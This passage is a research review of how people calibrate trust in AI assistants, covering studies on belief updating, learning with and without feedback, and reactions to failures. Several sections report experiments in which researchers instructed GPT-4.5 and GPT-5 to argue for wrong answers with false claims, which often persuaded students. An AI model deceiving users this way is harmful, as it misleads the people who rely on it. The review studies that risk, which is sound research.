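Here α is a fixed learning rate. If α is 0.1 and a person believes the automation is 75% accurate, a wrong recommendation lowers that belief by 7.5 points, whether it is the third outcome or the three-hundredth. Someone who learns this way notices changes in accuracy faster than someone following the Beta-Bernoulli rule, but their estimate keeps fluctuating even when the accuracy is constant. Since the students had no warning of the changes, it was sensible to give extra weight to recent outcomes, so departing from the Beta-Bernoulli rule isn't always a mistake.

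### Learning at half the expected rate

*Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) kept the accuracy fixed within each task, which makes the rule a fairer benchmark. The study recruited 240 American adults from Prolific to do three tasks with what appeared to be the same AI assistant. Its answers were scripted to be right 30% of the time when checking grammar, 60% when planning a day's travel and 90% when answering questions about pictures. Each person did ten trials per task, for a total of 7,200 trials across the study, and the order of the tasks varied between people.

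On each trial, participants chose whether to answer the question themselves or leave it to the AI. They then saw the AI's answer, their own if they had given one, and the correct answer. Finally, they estimated from 0 to 100 how likely the AI was to be right on the next trial. This estimate is an accuracy belief, whereas the participants in the glass factory gave only a general rating of trust.

To apply the rule, Biswas and colleagues needed a value of S for each person and task. Before the first trial, they asked participants how likely the AI was to be right, and what their estimate would be if its next answer was correct and if it was wrong. Under the rule, the gap between the last two estimates equals 1/(S + 1). For someone who starts at 70%, answers of 73% and 64% give a gap of about 9 points, so S is about 10, while answers of 80% and 47% give a gap of 33 points, so S is 2.

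Biswas and colleagues then compared each actual change in belief with the change the rule required. A slope of 1 between the two would mean that people updated as much as they should. The slope was 0.52, so they updated too little. When the rule required a rise of four points, people's estimates rose by about two on average.

That slope comes from only 3,430 changes, because many people gave unusable answers to the hypothetical questions, such as saying that they would think better of the AI after a wrong answer than after a correct one. With looser checks, or with an assumed S of 5, 10 or 20 for people whose answers were unusable, the slope was between 0.47 and 0.49, so the result doesn't depend much on how Biswas and colleagues handled those people. It does depend on how accurately people answered the hypothetical questions. If people overestimate how strongly they would react to an outcome,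 their S will be too low, and the changes calculated from the rule will be too large. The slope therefore shows only that people updated about half as much as their own earlier answers implied.

Slow updating explains only part of the error in people's beliefs. Suppose someone starts the grammar task with p = 0.7 and S = 10, and the AI gets three of its ten answers right. By the rule, they should finish at (7 + 3)/20, or 50%. If they updated at half that rate, they would finish at about 60%, which is 30 points too high. But even with perfect updating they would be 20 points too high, because they started too optimistic and saw only ten outcomes.

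Participants acted on their beliefs to some extent. Other things being equal, believing the AI to be ten points more accurate raised the odds of leaving a question to it by about 21%, while ten points more confidence in their own ability lowered them by about 14%. This agrees with the earlier formula for switching, in which people should compare these two beliefs. Biswas and colleagues conclude that beliefs about the AI mattered more than self-confidence, but the two estimates are uncertain enough that the difference between them could easily be due to chance.

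### Beliefs carried from one task to the next

People carried some of their opinion of the AI from one task into the next. If one person's estimate of the AI's accuracy was ten points higher than another's at the end of a task, it was typically still about three points higher at the start of the next, or four by a simpler calculation. Biswas and colleagues see this as a failure to reset, since the AI's accuracy in one task had no bearing on its accuracy in the next.

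Much of the relationship may arise because some people give higher numbers than others. Each extra point on a five-point scale of general trust in automation went with a starting belief about eight points higher. When Biswas and colleagues compared people only with themselves, the carry-over from every ten points fell to 0.4 points and was no longer significant. But that comparison probably understates the carry-over, because each person moved between tasks only twice. Someone who happened to start the second task with an unusually high belief would tend to finish it high as well. If they then began the third task at a more normal level, this would count as evidence against carry-over in the calculation.

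Better evidence comes from the AI's actual accuracy in the previous task, which depended on the task order that Biswas and colleagues assigned. People who had just seen 90% accuracy began the next task about five points higher than they would have after seeing 30%. This is a real effect of earlier outcomes, but small for a 60-point difference in accuracy. Each level of accuracy belonged to one task, so people may have been responding partly to the kind of task they had just finished.

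Participants may have been reasonable to carry over some of what they learned from one task to another. Biswas and colleagues treat no carry-over as the rational benchmark, but participants thought they were using one assistant. Someone who sees an assistant fail repeatedly at grammar has some reason to suspect that it is badly made and to expect a little less of its travel plans. Expecting the same accuracy on every task would be a mistake, but participants came nowhere near doing that.

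### Estimates that stayed the same

*The Belief Update Gate* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026), by the same researchers, reanalyses the data. Participants left their estimate unchanged after 67.3% of trials, and changed it by less than five points or not at all after 76.4%. They therefore rarely made the small, cautious changes after each outcome that an average slope of one half suggests. The slope was 0.494 over all trials, which is the earlier result, calculated with an assumed S of 10 where necessary. Among only the estimates that changed, it was 0.949.

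Biswas and colleagues warn against concluding that people either ignore an outcome or learn from it almost perfectly, because they selected the trials by the response they were trying to measure. Leaving out every case in which someone failed to respond makes the remaining responses look stronger. Suppose three people see four correct recommendations in a row, each of which should raise their estimate of the model's accuracy by four points.

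| | Changes in actual belief | Changes in reported belief | Average of all reported changes | Average without the zeros |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person A reports every change | 2, 2, 2, 2 | 2, 2, 2, 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Person B moves the slider only for a change of at least four points | 2, 2, 2, 2 | 0, 4, 0, 4 | 2 | 4 |
| Person C ignores every other outcome | 0, 4, 0, 4 | 0, 4, 0, 4 | 2 | 4 |

All three average half of what the rule requires. If we leave out the zeros, B and C seem to follow the rule exactly. C does follow it after the outcomes that he or she noticed, but B's belief moves only half as far as it should after every outcome, and B seems accurate only because of how he or she uses the slider. Since B and C give identical reports, we cannot tell them apart from the reports alone.

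People's estimates were more likely to change after an outcome that was far from what they had expected. This doesn't show whether people are like B or C either, because a surprising outcome is more likely both to catch C's attention and to make adjusting the slider seem worthwhile to B. Participants had to give an estimate after each of thirty trials, and some may have left it unchanged because they were tired. According to Strickland and colleagues, recent research suggests that sudden jumps in other probability estimates may also have occurred because changing an answer took more effort than leaving it.

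Some participants, however, never changed their estimates in thirty trials, although the outcomes they saw were just as surprising as everyone else's. Their estimates were off by an average of 29.5 points at both the start and the end of the tasks, while the other participants' average error fell from 30.5 points to 21.1. Accuracy therefore doesn't explain why they kept the same estimates. It is impossible to say whether they learned something privately.

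Biswas and colleagues also tried to classify each sequence of ten estimates by the kind of learning behind it. A model in which the estimate never changes was the best fit for 35.5% of the sequences they could classify, more than any other model. But when they simulated sequences from that model, their method correctly identified only 60% of them, and it did worse with every other model. Ten estimates are too few to show reliably how one person learns. Rewarding people for accurate estimates, or asking for them less often, might at least reduce how often people repeat an estimate for lack of effort.

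This result is awkward for anyone who infers trust from changed answers. Reported beliefs can also stay the same while the underlying belief changes, even though they seem to be a natural check on behaviour. In the glass factory, ratings changed a great deal while behaviour hardly changed. If people report their beliefs with a slider they seldom touch, their behaviour could change a great deal while their ratings hardly change.

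### Longer use and delayed feedback

All of these experiments took place in a single sitting or gave feedback within moments, whereas people at work often use a system for months and learn only later whether it was right. Fer, Lafond and colleagues (2025), in *A Predictive Model of Human Trust Evolution Over Time in AI-Based Recommendations*, came somewhat closer to this with a study that ran over several weeks. They asked 53 volunteers to look for soldiers in photographs during five sessions, each two days apart. Each session had thirty images. Participants had thirty seconds to make an initial judgement of each image, saw the AI's recommendation for five seconds, and then had ten seconds to give a final judgement. They rated their trust in the AI from 1 to 7 at the start of each session and after every ten images.

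The day after each session, all participants saw how they ranked among the participants. One group also saw how many points they, the AI and their final judgements had scored. Another also went over six of the images with the correct answers and the AI's explanations. The third group saw only their ranking.

Fer and colleagues used these data to predict the trust ratings. Their best model accounted for about 70% of the variation, with a typical error of 0.65 points on the seven-point scale. Most of this accuracy came from information about who the participant was. The model accounted for 52% of the variation without the participant's first trust rating, and 61% without the number identifying the participant. Removing any other single piece of information lowered the figure by little more than two percentage points at most. Removing the difference between the AI's errors and the participant's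 slightly improved the predictions.

This is weak evidence that people's trust depends far more on their initial attitude than on how well the AI performs. Only one of the three groups received the AI's overall score, and the model treated the difference in errors as zero for everybody else. The model also needed other ratings from the same people to use their identifying numbers, so it was partly filling gaps in the records of people it already had data on, which is much easier than predicting how a new user's trust will develop.

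Fer and colleagues left the first session out of their models because trust ratings varied much more in it than in later sessions. They interpret this variation as a sign that people were still building trust. If so, outcomes can't have influenced that process during the first session, since participants got their first feedback the following day. During the session, they could see how often the AI agreed with their initial judgements, but not how often it was right.

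## What people learn when outcomes stay hidden

Outside the laboratory, people often never find out whether a model was right. *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited* (Lu and Yin, 2021) gives the example of a college that turns down an applicant and so never learns how the student would have done. People also tend to consult an assistant about things they don't know, which makes its mistakes hard to spot.

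People who can't see outcomes have to judge a model by indirect signs, such as whether its answers match their own on questions they feel sure about, how confident it sounds, and whether any of its answers are plainly absurd. Other signs have little to do with accuracy. For instance, *Trust is a two-way street* (2025) suggests that people may be more willing to follow an advisor who shows trust in them.

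### What agreement can reveal

Agreement is useful because two sources that are both usually right will usually agree. Suppose a question has two possible answers, a person gets a share q of such questions right, a model gets a share m right, and their mistakes are unrelated. Then

agreement rate = q × m + (1 − q) × (1 − m)

Here q × m is the chance that both are right, and (1 − q) × (1 − m) is the chance that both are wrong and therefore give the same answer. The table compares a model that is right 80% of the time with one that is right 60%.

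| Person's own accuracy | Agreement with the 80% model | Agreement with the 60% model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 0 points |
| 70% | 62% | 54% | 8 points |
| 90% | 74% | 58% | 16 points |

A person who is only guessing can't learn which of two models is better from how often each agrees with them. Someone who is right 70% of the time can, but slowly, because over twenty questions the better model would agree with them only one or two more times. Agreement is most informative on questions the person is good at, so people who can tell which questions those are should give it more weight there and little weight where they were guessing.

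Pescetelli and Yeung call this the agreement-in-confidence heuristic in *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation*. It works only if the person's confidence is a good guide to their accuracy and the model doesn't share their mistakes. A model that makes the same mistakes will agree with the person more often than the formula predicts, and will seem more accurate than it is.

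### Learning about human advisors

Psychologists found some time ago that people can learn an advisor's quality without feedback. Yaniv and Kleinberger asked people for the years of historical events and gave them advice in the form of a best guess and a range. According to *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, they suggested three ways in which people might have recognised the better advisors:

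- A very wide range, such as 1100 to 2020, shows that the advisor isn't confident.
- A very poor guess, such as 1450 for the signing of the US constitution, shows that the advisor knows little.
- A close guess, such as 1778, may remind people of something they half know, so that they can check the advice against their own memory.

A single numerical answer may be enough to discredit an advisor, because it can be very wrong, such as a date that is off by several centuries. A wrong yes-or-no answer reveals much less about the advisor, because these errors don't vary in size.

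Pescetelli and Yeung showed 46 people two boxes of dots for 160 milliseconds and asked which box held more. They adjusted the difficulty for each person so that everyone was right about 71% of the time. People gave an initial judgement with a confidence rating, heard a recorded voice recommend left or right, and then gave a final judgement with a new rating. Half of them heard a tone whenever their final judgement was wrong, while the other half got no feedback on individual answers.

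Each person heard about a hundred recommendations from each of four advisors, who had different faces and voices. Two advisors were right 80% of the time and two 60%. At each level, one advisor was always right when she said she was sure, while the other's confidence was unrelated to whether she was right. The study measured influence by how far a person's confidence moved towards the advice. Even without feedback, people were influenced more by the more accurate advisors, and more by those whose confidence was informative. The groups with and without feedback did not differ significantly in this, but with 23 people in each, the study could have missed a moderate difference.

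In that experiment the advisors' mistakes were unrelated to the listener's, so accurate advisors also agreed more often. A second experiment, with another 46 people, separated accuracy from agreement. One advisor was right 80% of the time but agreed with the listener only 60% of the time, because she mostly disagreed when the listener was wrong. Another was right 60% of the time but agreed 80% of the time. She repeated the listener's mistakes so often that her agreement was slight evidence that the listener was wrong.

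Without feedback, people gave higher trust ratings to advisors who agreed with them more often, and an advisor's accuracy had no detectable effect on the ratings. Accuracy had some effect on how much advisors influenced people, but agreement accounted for about three times as much of the variation. With feedback, people still gave higher ratings to advisors who agreed with them more, but accuracy had the larger effect.

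Pescetelli and Yeung use confidence to explain why an advisor's accuracy affects their influence. People tend to be more confident when they are right, so if two advisors agree with them equally often, the more accurate one agrees with more of their confident answers. In their simulation, a learner that weighted agreement by confidence distinguished between such advisors.

The accurate advisor could have had more influence even if people learned nothing about her accuracy. An accurate advisor disagrees mostly when the person is wrong, and therefore often when the person is unsure and easier to sway. A learned difference in influence should grow at first, but time had no significant effect on the results of the first experiment. People may have learned too quickly for the analysis to show it, though, since it grouped together at least twenty encounters with each advisor.

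### Models that share people's mistakes

Lu and Yin tested whether people also judge machine-learning models by whether the models agree with them. They returned to the speed-dating task and first ran a pilot study to find pairs of daters on which most people gave the same answer and felt confident in it. The majority was right about fourteen of the twenty pairs Lu and Yin chose, so confidence was a mediocre guide to accuracy here.

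In the first experiment, 301 Mechanical Turk workers judged these twenty pairs with recommendations from one of three models, and received no feedback throughout the experiment. The models gave the majority's answer on 40%, 70% or 100% of the pairs, but each was right on fourteen. To keep accuracy equal, Lu and Yin started with a model that always gave the majority's answer and reversed its answers two at a time, one where the majority was right and one where it was wrong. Everyone then judged ten more pairs, which people in the pilot had felt unsure about. All three models made identical recommendations on these, so any difference in reliance had to come from what workers had seen in the first twenty.

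Workers followed the model more on the last ten pairs if it had agreed with them more on the first twenty. The difference between the models with the highest and lowest agreement was 0.34 standard deviations for the agreement fraction and 0.49 for the switch fraction. These differences are about as large as the effect of a high stated accuracy in the earlier speed-dating experiments. Workers also thought the agreeing model was more accurate and competent, although all three models had the same score.

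On the first twenty pairs, the agreeing model repeated all six of the majority's mistakes, so a typical worker would have gained nothing by following it. The model with the lowest agreement was right about those six pairs, though it was wrong about six others. A perfect model would have agreed with the majority on only fourteen of the twenty pairs, so a typical worker who treated her own confident answers as correct would have estimated its accuracy at 70% and the agreeing model's at 100%. People can therefore rely too much on a model that shares their mistakes and too little on one that could correct them.

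A second experiment, with 466 workers, tested whether the effect persists when people know the model's score. The models agreed with the majority on 50% or 80% of the first twenty pairs and were right on 50% or 80% of them. This time workers saw the model's score before the last ten pairs. They relied more on models that had scored 80%, but earlier agreement no longer had a significant overall effect. Among workers whose model had scored 80%, those who had agreed with it less switched to its answers more, but this difference wasn't significant.

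Lu and Yin suspect that these workers had begun to doubt themselves. The arithmetic supports this, because the same model score implies different things about a worker's own ability depending on how often she disagreed with the model. If she disagreed on ten of twenty pairs and then learns that the model got sixteen right, she got at most fourteen right herself. She might have got all twenty right if she disagreed on only four.

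The third experiment, in which nobody saw a score, varied how sure people felt about the pairs on which they agreed with the model and the pairs on which they disagreed. Disagreeing with the model when they felt sure reduced people's reliance on it only if they had also felt sure when they agreed with it. If people had mostly agreed with the model on pairs they were unsure about, how sure they were when they disagreed made no detectable difference. Lu and Yin worry that people who feel they know little about a subject may not be alarmed when a model contradicts the few things they are sure of.

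This result is less certain than the others. The four groups differed in how often they agreed with the model, so Lu and Yin analysed only the 308 of 402 workers who agreed with it on at most eight of twelve pairs. The experimental conditions affected who met that limit, so the remaining groups were no longer strictly comparable.

### Assistants with good and bad records

People can question a conversational assistant and judge its reasons, which gives them more information than a yes or no. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones and colleagues tested whether this helps. Students answered thirty two-option questions on physics, probability, logic and general knowledge, such as whether a billiard ball or a model of the Earth scaled to the same size would be smoother. They then discussed five of the questions with GPT-4.5 (since retired). The researchers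 told the model which answer to argue for and allowed it to make false claims.

The first four conversations established the assistant's track record. It argued for the right answer in all four with some students, in two with others, and in none with the rest. Each student had answered these four questions very confidently, two correctly and two incorrectly. In the fifth conversation, the assistant always argued against the student's initial judgement on a question the student had been unsure about. That judgement was wrong for a random half of the students, so with them the assistant argued for the right answer.

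The fifth conversation is needed to separate trust from the quality of the argument. In the first four, an assistant that is always right may persuade more students because they have come to trust it, or just because true claims are easier to defend. In the fifth, assistants with good and bad records are equally likely to argue for the truth, so if their success still differs, the likely reason is what students learned earlier. The separation isn't quite perfect, because the model had access to its earlier conversations with the student, which may have affected how it argued.

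In the first experiment, 123 students learned the correct answer after each conversation. In the second, 128 students had the same conversations but never saw the correct answers. The table shows how many students in each experiment adopted the assistant's answer in the final conversation.

| Assistant's record in the first four conversations | With feedback | Without feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Always right | 95% | 90% |
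| Right half the time | 80% | 88% |
| Never right | 61% | 89% |

With feedback, the assistant that had always been right was significantly more persuasive than the one that had never been right. Neither differed significantly on this measure from the assistant with a mixed record. Without feedback, the assistant's record made no visible difference. The groups were so small that the experiment could have missed a gap of about ten points between the best and worst records, but not a gap of 34 points like the one in the first experiment.

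Even with feedback, an assistant that had been wrong four times in a row persuaded 61% of students, significantly more than the estimated 40% who would have switched by chance. Switching could have been reasonable, depending on what students believed beforehand. If a student initially believed the assistant was 80% accurate, as firmly as if they had seen ten earlier cases, four mistakes should lower that estimate to 8/14, or 57%, by the Beta-Bernoulli rule. The average student was only about 60% sure of their initial judgement in the final conversation, so the choice would have been close. If the student had held the same 80% belief only as firmly as if they had seen two cases, it should have fallen to 27%, and they should have rejected the advice.

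Students with feedback could tell that the assistant was often wrong, but not why. When it had been wrong every time, they thought it about equally likely that it had made honest mistakes and that someone had instructed it to mislead them. The difference matters because an assistant instructed to mislead may give its worst advice on the most important question.

### Resisting an argument without blaming its source

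Students without feedback rejected some of the assistant's arguments. In their first conversation, before the assistant had a track record, it persuaded 88% of those it disagreed with when it argued for the right answer and 54% when it argued for the wrong one. Yet students who had resisted false arguments earlier were just as easy to persuade at the end.

Jones and colleagues suggest that students may have been sure enough to keep their own answer, but not sure enough to conclude that the assistant was unreliable. They kept their belief about the question without lowering their belief about the assistant's accuracy enough to affect their behaviour. Afterwards, they did say that the assistant which had always been right made fewer errors than the others, so they may have noticed a difference that didn't affect their reliance.

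Resistance to false arguments also depended on confidence. The researchers pooled 677 disagreements with AI assistants from all four experiments, using only first and final conversations. True and false claims were about equally persuasive to people who had rated their confidence at 50%, but true claims succeeded about 17 percentage points more often among people who had rated it at 90%. Almost all of this difference came from people who had initially been right, because the more confident of them were much harder to persuade. People who know little about a subject are therefore more likely to be persuaded by a well-argued false claim.

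### Conversations and bare hints

The first two experiments took place at different times, so their students may have differed in motivation or attitudes to AI. The third removed this problem by randomly assigning 420 students to receive feedback or not. It also tested whether conversation helps people learn. Half of the students talked with the assistant as before, while the other half saw only the answer it recommended, without reasons.

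This time the final question was the one each student had answered correctly with the most confidence, which averaged 95%. The assistant always argued for the wrong answer, so anyone who switched made a mistake.

| | Assistant always right before | Assistant never right before |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation, with feedback | 67% | 21% |
| Conversation, without feedback | 38% | 48% |
| Hint, with feedback | 25% | 6% |
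| Hint, without feedback | 19% | 16% |

The main result held, so it doesn't depend on people being unsure of the final answer. With feedback, students who talked with the assistant were far more likely to switch if it had a good record. Without feedback, they switched slightly more often if it had a bad record, but this difference could easily be due to chance. The good record also led two thirds of students to give up a correct answer they had been almost certain of.

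Conversations persuaded more people than hints did (42% against 17% overall), but the assistant's record mattered for both. With feedback, a good record rather than a bad one multiplied the odds of switching by about eight in conversations and about five for hints, a difference that was not statistically significant. The gap in switching rates between good and bad records was larger for conversations, at 46 percentage points against 19, but this is weak evidence that people learn more by talking, because switching was much less common with hints to begin with. The record had a larger effect on changes in confidence in conversations than with hints, but this result only just reached significance.

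Jones and colleagues take this as a sign that students mainly learned whether the assistant's answer was a reliable clue, as they might learn to read a warning light, and didn't need to build rapport with the assistant. That seems the simplest account, but with only 39 to 61 students in each of the eight groups, the experiment could have missed a moderate extra benefit of conversation.

### Human advisors compared with AI

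For the fourth experiment, Jones and colleagues recruited American adults, rather than students, through Prolific. The advisor was either GPT-5 or another participant, but the 263 people who received advice knew it only as "an advisor". Everyone got feedback. The advisor was right in either all or half of the first four conversations, and in the last conversation it again argued against the person's initial judgement.

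| Advisor | Always right before | Right half the time before |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 90% | 55% |
| Another participant | 51% | 45% |

A good record made the AI much more persuasive but had no significant effect on how persuasive human advisors were. This is odd if people were learning only how reliable each advisor was, because human and AI advisors with the same record were equally reliable. One possible explanation is that people expect a machine to behave more consistently, so they treat its past successes as better evidence about its next answer. Most people who talked with GPT-5 recognised it as an AI, as this explanation requires.

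Jones and colleagues also suggest that human advisors undermined their own track records by explaining their answers badly. Their messages were about a quarter as long as GPT-5's. Even when arguing for the right answer, they made a false statement in 35% of conversations, compared with 5% for GPT-5. One, for example, claimed that "the helium in the balloon makes it defy gravity". A person who hears that may decide the advisor was right by luck. The experiment can't distinguish between the two explanations, because the AI advisors were both machines and better at arguing.

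Everyone in the fourth experiment received feedback, so it doesn't test whether older adults would learn without it. The finding about learning without feedback comes from students at one American university, with an average age of about 21, who all talked with or saw hints from a single assistant. They earned nothing extra for correct answers, so they may have paid less attention to the assistant's mistakes than someone with money or health at stake.

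### Why some people could learn without feedback

Pescetelli and Yeung found that people could distinguish good advisors from bad ones without feedback, while Jones and colleagues found no sign of this in the final conversations. Much of the difference probably comes from what people could learn from agreement in each experiment.

In the first experiment with dots, people were right about 71% of the time and more confident when they were right, so accurate advisors agreed with them more often than inaccurate ones did. The students in the conversation experiments got about half of the questions right, and 45% of their answers were wrong even when they had rated them at 90% confidence or above. By the agreement formula, someone who is right 55% of the time would agree with a perfect assistant on 55% of questions and with one that is always wrong on 45%.

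Jones and colleagues deliberately chose questions that removed even that small difference, so that students could learn only from the quality of the arguments. Of the questions students felt sure about, they had answered two correctly and two wrongly. An assistant that was always right therefore agreed with them twice and disagreed twice, and so did an assistant that was never right. The result shows that students couldn't use the quality of the arguments to form a lasting judgement of the assistant, but not that people without feedback learn nothing from agreement. Lu and Yin's workers clearly did use agreement.

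The students also had less experience, with four conversations before the one that counted, while people in the dots experiment heard each voice about a hundred times. Yaniv and Kleinberger's advisors could only give a date and a range, but an assistant can explain away an answer that looks implausible. In conversations, GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 made false statements 94% of the time when they had to defend a wrong answer, and most students still had no way to check those statements.

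People who use an assistant for months may get better at judging how far to trust it, especially if they sometimes ask about subjects they know well. But an assistant that is good at those subjects may be poor at others, and whether it agrees with people's own views can't show much about its accuracy on the questions where they most need help. Researchers have tested only the extremes, giving people an authoritative answer after every conversation or never. In everyday use, people may later see a bill, a doctor's second opinion or a contradictory web page, and they have to decide how far to trust that evidence too.

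## Why a failure moves people more than a success

People seem to lose trust in a model more easily than they gain it, as Yu and colleagues conclude from the glass factory study. Participants rated their trust in a quality monitor after every outcome, on a scale from 0 to 1. One wrong recommendation lowered trust by 0.17 on average, two in a row by 0.32 and three in a row by 0.58. Successes had a smaller effect, and those after the second in a row made no significant difference. Four in a row raised trust by 0.203 and five by 0.205.

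These numbers describe ratings, not revised judgements, because participants gave no initial judgement that they could revise.

The statistical tests also make the results look more certain than they are. Yu and colleagues compared the monitors' final ratings using a test with 80 degrees of freedom for error. Twenty-one people rating four monitors give 84 averages, and 84 − 4 = 80, so the test treats the averages as if they came from 84 different people. A test that allowed for repeated ratings by the same people would have 60. Yu and colleagues report no degrees of freedom for the streaks, but their t value for one failure against one success is 16.21. If they had compared one pair of averages per person, the mean difference would have to be about 3.5 times its standard deviation, which would make the participants remarkably alike. More probably, they counted every streak as a separate observation.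 The direction of the result may well be right, but 21 people can't support such extreme significance levels.

Yu and colleagues also say that each further failure lowers trust more than the one before, but this claim depends on the third failure, which lowered trust by 0.26. The second lowered it slightly less than the first (0.15 against 0.17). If the errors fell at random, the whole experiment had only about twenty runs of three failures, and about three quarters of them came from the worst monitor.

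As people gained experience over the thirty trials, failures reduced their trust less and less. The effect of successes grew for about nine trials, peaked between trials 10 and 18, and then declined. Yu and colleagues call these phases learning, adjustment and fine-tuning, but only the final decline was statistically significant.

### How uneven the changes should be

A failure should often change a person's opinion more than a success does. Suppose someone expects a model to be right 80% of the time, as firmly as if they had already seen it get eight of ten cases right. Under the Beta-Bernoulli rule, a success raises the expected accuracy from 8/10 (0.800) to 9/11 (0.818), while a failure lowers it to 8/11 (0.727). The fall is four times as large as the rise, even though this person weighs both outcomes correctly.

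To get the general result, let p be the accuracy belief and S its strength in imaginary earlier cases. Then

rise after a success = (Sp + 1)/(S + 1) − p = (1 − p)/(S + 1)

fall after a failure = p − Sp/(S + 1) = p/(S + 1)

Dividing the fall by the rise gives

fall / rise = p/(1 − p)

The table shows the changes for different expectations when S is 10.

| Expected accuracy | Rise after a success | Fall after a failure | Fall divided by rise |
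|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 6.4 points | 2.7 points | 0.43 |
| 50% | 4.5 points | 4.5 points | 1 |
| 80% | 1.8 points | 7.3 points | 4 |
| 95% | 0.5 points | 8.6 points | 19 |

A failure moves people more than a success only when they expect the model to be right more than half the time. Someone who expects 30% accuracy should learn more from a success.

The uneven steps balance out over time. A person who expects 80% accuracy should see about four successes for every failure, and four rises of 1.8 points cancel one fall of 7.3. If successes and failures had equal effects, that person's belief would tend to climb even when the model did exactly as well as expected. For anyone who follows the laws of probability, a single failure should lower expected accuracy p/(1 − p) times as much as a single success raises it, where p is the accuracy they expected beforehand. This holds whatever the shape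 of their prior belief, not only under the Beta-Bernoulli rule, unless they expect the model to get better or worse.

Both changes shrink with experience, but the ratio between them stays the same. If the person above sees twenty more cases and the model gets 80% of them right, the next success should raise the belief by 0.6 points and the next failure should lower it by 2.6. This would explain the declining effect of failures in the glass factory. The early growth in the effect of successes is harder to explain. It may be noise, or people may have had more trust to regain after seeing the first errors.

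### What would show a bias

To show that people overreact to failures, a researcher needs to find that they lower their accuracy estimate after a failure by more than p/(1 − p) times as much as they raise it after a success, where p is the accuracy they expected. If someone who expects 80% accuracy raises their estimate by 1.8 points after a success but lowers it by 14.6 after a failure, the ratio is about 8 instead of 4, so they give failures twice the weight they should. Such a person would also stay too pessimistic: if their learning rates were fixed, and twice as large for failures as for successes, their estimate for a model that is right 80% of the time would settle at around 67%. Testing for either effect requires knowing the person's estimate, and the ratio test requires knowing it just before each outcome.

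Yu and colleagues collected only ratings of trust, which needn't be proportional to beliefs about accuracy, but we can make a rough comparison if we assume they are. Rescaling each person's ratings didn't change the ratio of falls to rises, because it stretched both equally. Under the Beta-Bernoulli rule, the ratio is also the same for streaks of equal length as for single outcomes. Three failures lowered trust by 0.58 and a run of successes raised it by about 0.20, a ratio of about 3, which is what a person who expects 75% accuracy should show. The three imperfect monitors were right 80% of the time on average, which would justify a ratio of 4, so we see no sign in these data that people overreacted to failures.

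The rule does not explain the large effect of the third failure, because it predicts that each failure in a row lowers the belief by less than the one before. From 80% with S = 10, three failures in a row should lower the belief by 7.3, 6.1 and 5.1 points. But people may reasonably suspect that a monitor has broken. Suppose someone thinks there is a 99% chance that a monitor works and is right 95% of the time, and a 1% chance that it is broken and right only half the time. They start by expecting the monitor to be right about 95% of the time. One failure lowers this to 91%, a second to 72% and a third to 54%. This person almost ignores the first failure and then loses confidence quickly, and both reactions are correct given what they believed at the start.

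### Learning rates for failures and successes

*Learning to Trust* (Li and Steyvers, 2026) came closer to the test we need, because it estimated how strongly people react to an outcome after allowing for how surprising it was. The study recruited 200 people on Prolific for fifty trials each. On each trial, people watched dots in two colours for one second, saw which colour an AI had picked as having more dots and how confident it was, and judged whether the AI was correct. They then learned the answer and earned a cent if their judgement was right. The two colours actually had equal numbers of dots, so people could succeed only by learning what the AI's confidence scores meant.

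The AI was right half the time in every group, but its confidence scores differed. With the overconfident AI, the scores were typically about 88% when it was right and 50% when it was wrong. With the underconfident AI, they were about 50% when it was right and 12% when it was wrong. People learned to correct for both biases. Between the first ten trials and the last ten, their accuracy rose from 55% to 87% with the overconfident AI and from 62% to 88% with the underconfident one.

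Li and Steyvers described each person's belief with the formula

log-odds that the AI is right = b + w × (log-odds of the AI's stated confidence)

Here b is baseline trust, which determines how likely the person thinks the AI is to be right when its confidence is 50%, and w is confidence sensitivity, or how much the person's belief rises with the AI's confidence. After each outcome, b changes much as a belief does under the delta rule, by a learning rate multiplied by the difference between outcome and belief. Because of that difference, an unexpected failure already changes b more than an expected success does. If the learning rate is also higher for failures, people are giving failures additional weight.

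| | Learning rate when the AI was right | Learning rate when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline trust, overconfident AI | 0.29 | 0.46 |
| Baseline trust, underconfident AI | 0.51 | 0.14 |
| Confidence sensitivity, overconfident AI | 0.55 | 0.05 |
| Confidence sensitivity, underconfident AI | 0.04 | 0.49 |

People's baseline trust responded more strongly to failures when the AI was overconfident, and more strongly to successes when it was underconfident. The learning rates for confidence sensitivity followed the opposite pattern. When the AI's confidence scores were neither too high nor too low, the learning rates for failures and successes were closer. These results count against a general tendency to give failures extra weight, because that would have raised the learning rate for failures in every group.

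Li and Steyvers think people learn most from the most informative outcomes, such as a mistake by a highly confident AI. That explanation doesn't fit their design very well. Under their settings, only about 2% of the overconfident AI's errors had a confidence score above 73%. People mainly had to learn that a score of 50% meant the AI was almost certainly wrong. The lowest learning rates for confidence sensitivity, 0.05 and 0.04, are also doubtful. The formula multiplies these rates by the log-odds of the AI's confidence, which are zero at 50%, and in both cases the scores clustered around 50%. The data therefore contain little information about how quickly people learned from such outcomes.

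Expectations also influenced reliance in a less artificial task. In *Trust in AI is dynamically updated based on users' expectations* (2025), people trying to detect deepfakes did equally well whether they received AI advice while deciding or after an initial evaluation. Computational modelling suggested that their willingness to agree with the AI changed with their trust, depending on how good they expected it to be. We would expect this from the ratio p/(1 − p), and it may help explain why a low score so badly damages trust in a model with a high stated accuracy.

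### Failures, successes and revised answers

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* measured how often students changed their answers after a conversation with an assistant that disagreed with them. In the first conversation experiment, which gave students feedback, an assistant that was always right persuaded 80% of these students in the first conversation and 95% in the fourth. The rate fell from 56% to 35% for an assistant that was always wrong, and from 77% to 54% for one that was right half the time. Jones and colleagues had expected students to be wary at first and to defer only to an assistant that had proved itself, but they concluded that trust starts high and is lost rather than gained.

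Comparing students who saw the outcomes with those who didn't gives a clearer estimate, because both groups had the same kinds of conversations. The table rearranges the switching rates for the final question to show the effect of feedback.

| | Always right before: without feedback → with feedback | Never right before: without feedback → with feedback |
|---|---|---|
| First two experiments | 90% → 95% (+5 points) | 89% → 61% (−28 points) |
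| Third experiment, conversations | 38% → 67% (+29 points) | 48% → 21% (−27 points) |
| Third experiment, hints | 19% → 25% (+6 points) | 16% → 6% (−10 points) |

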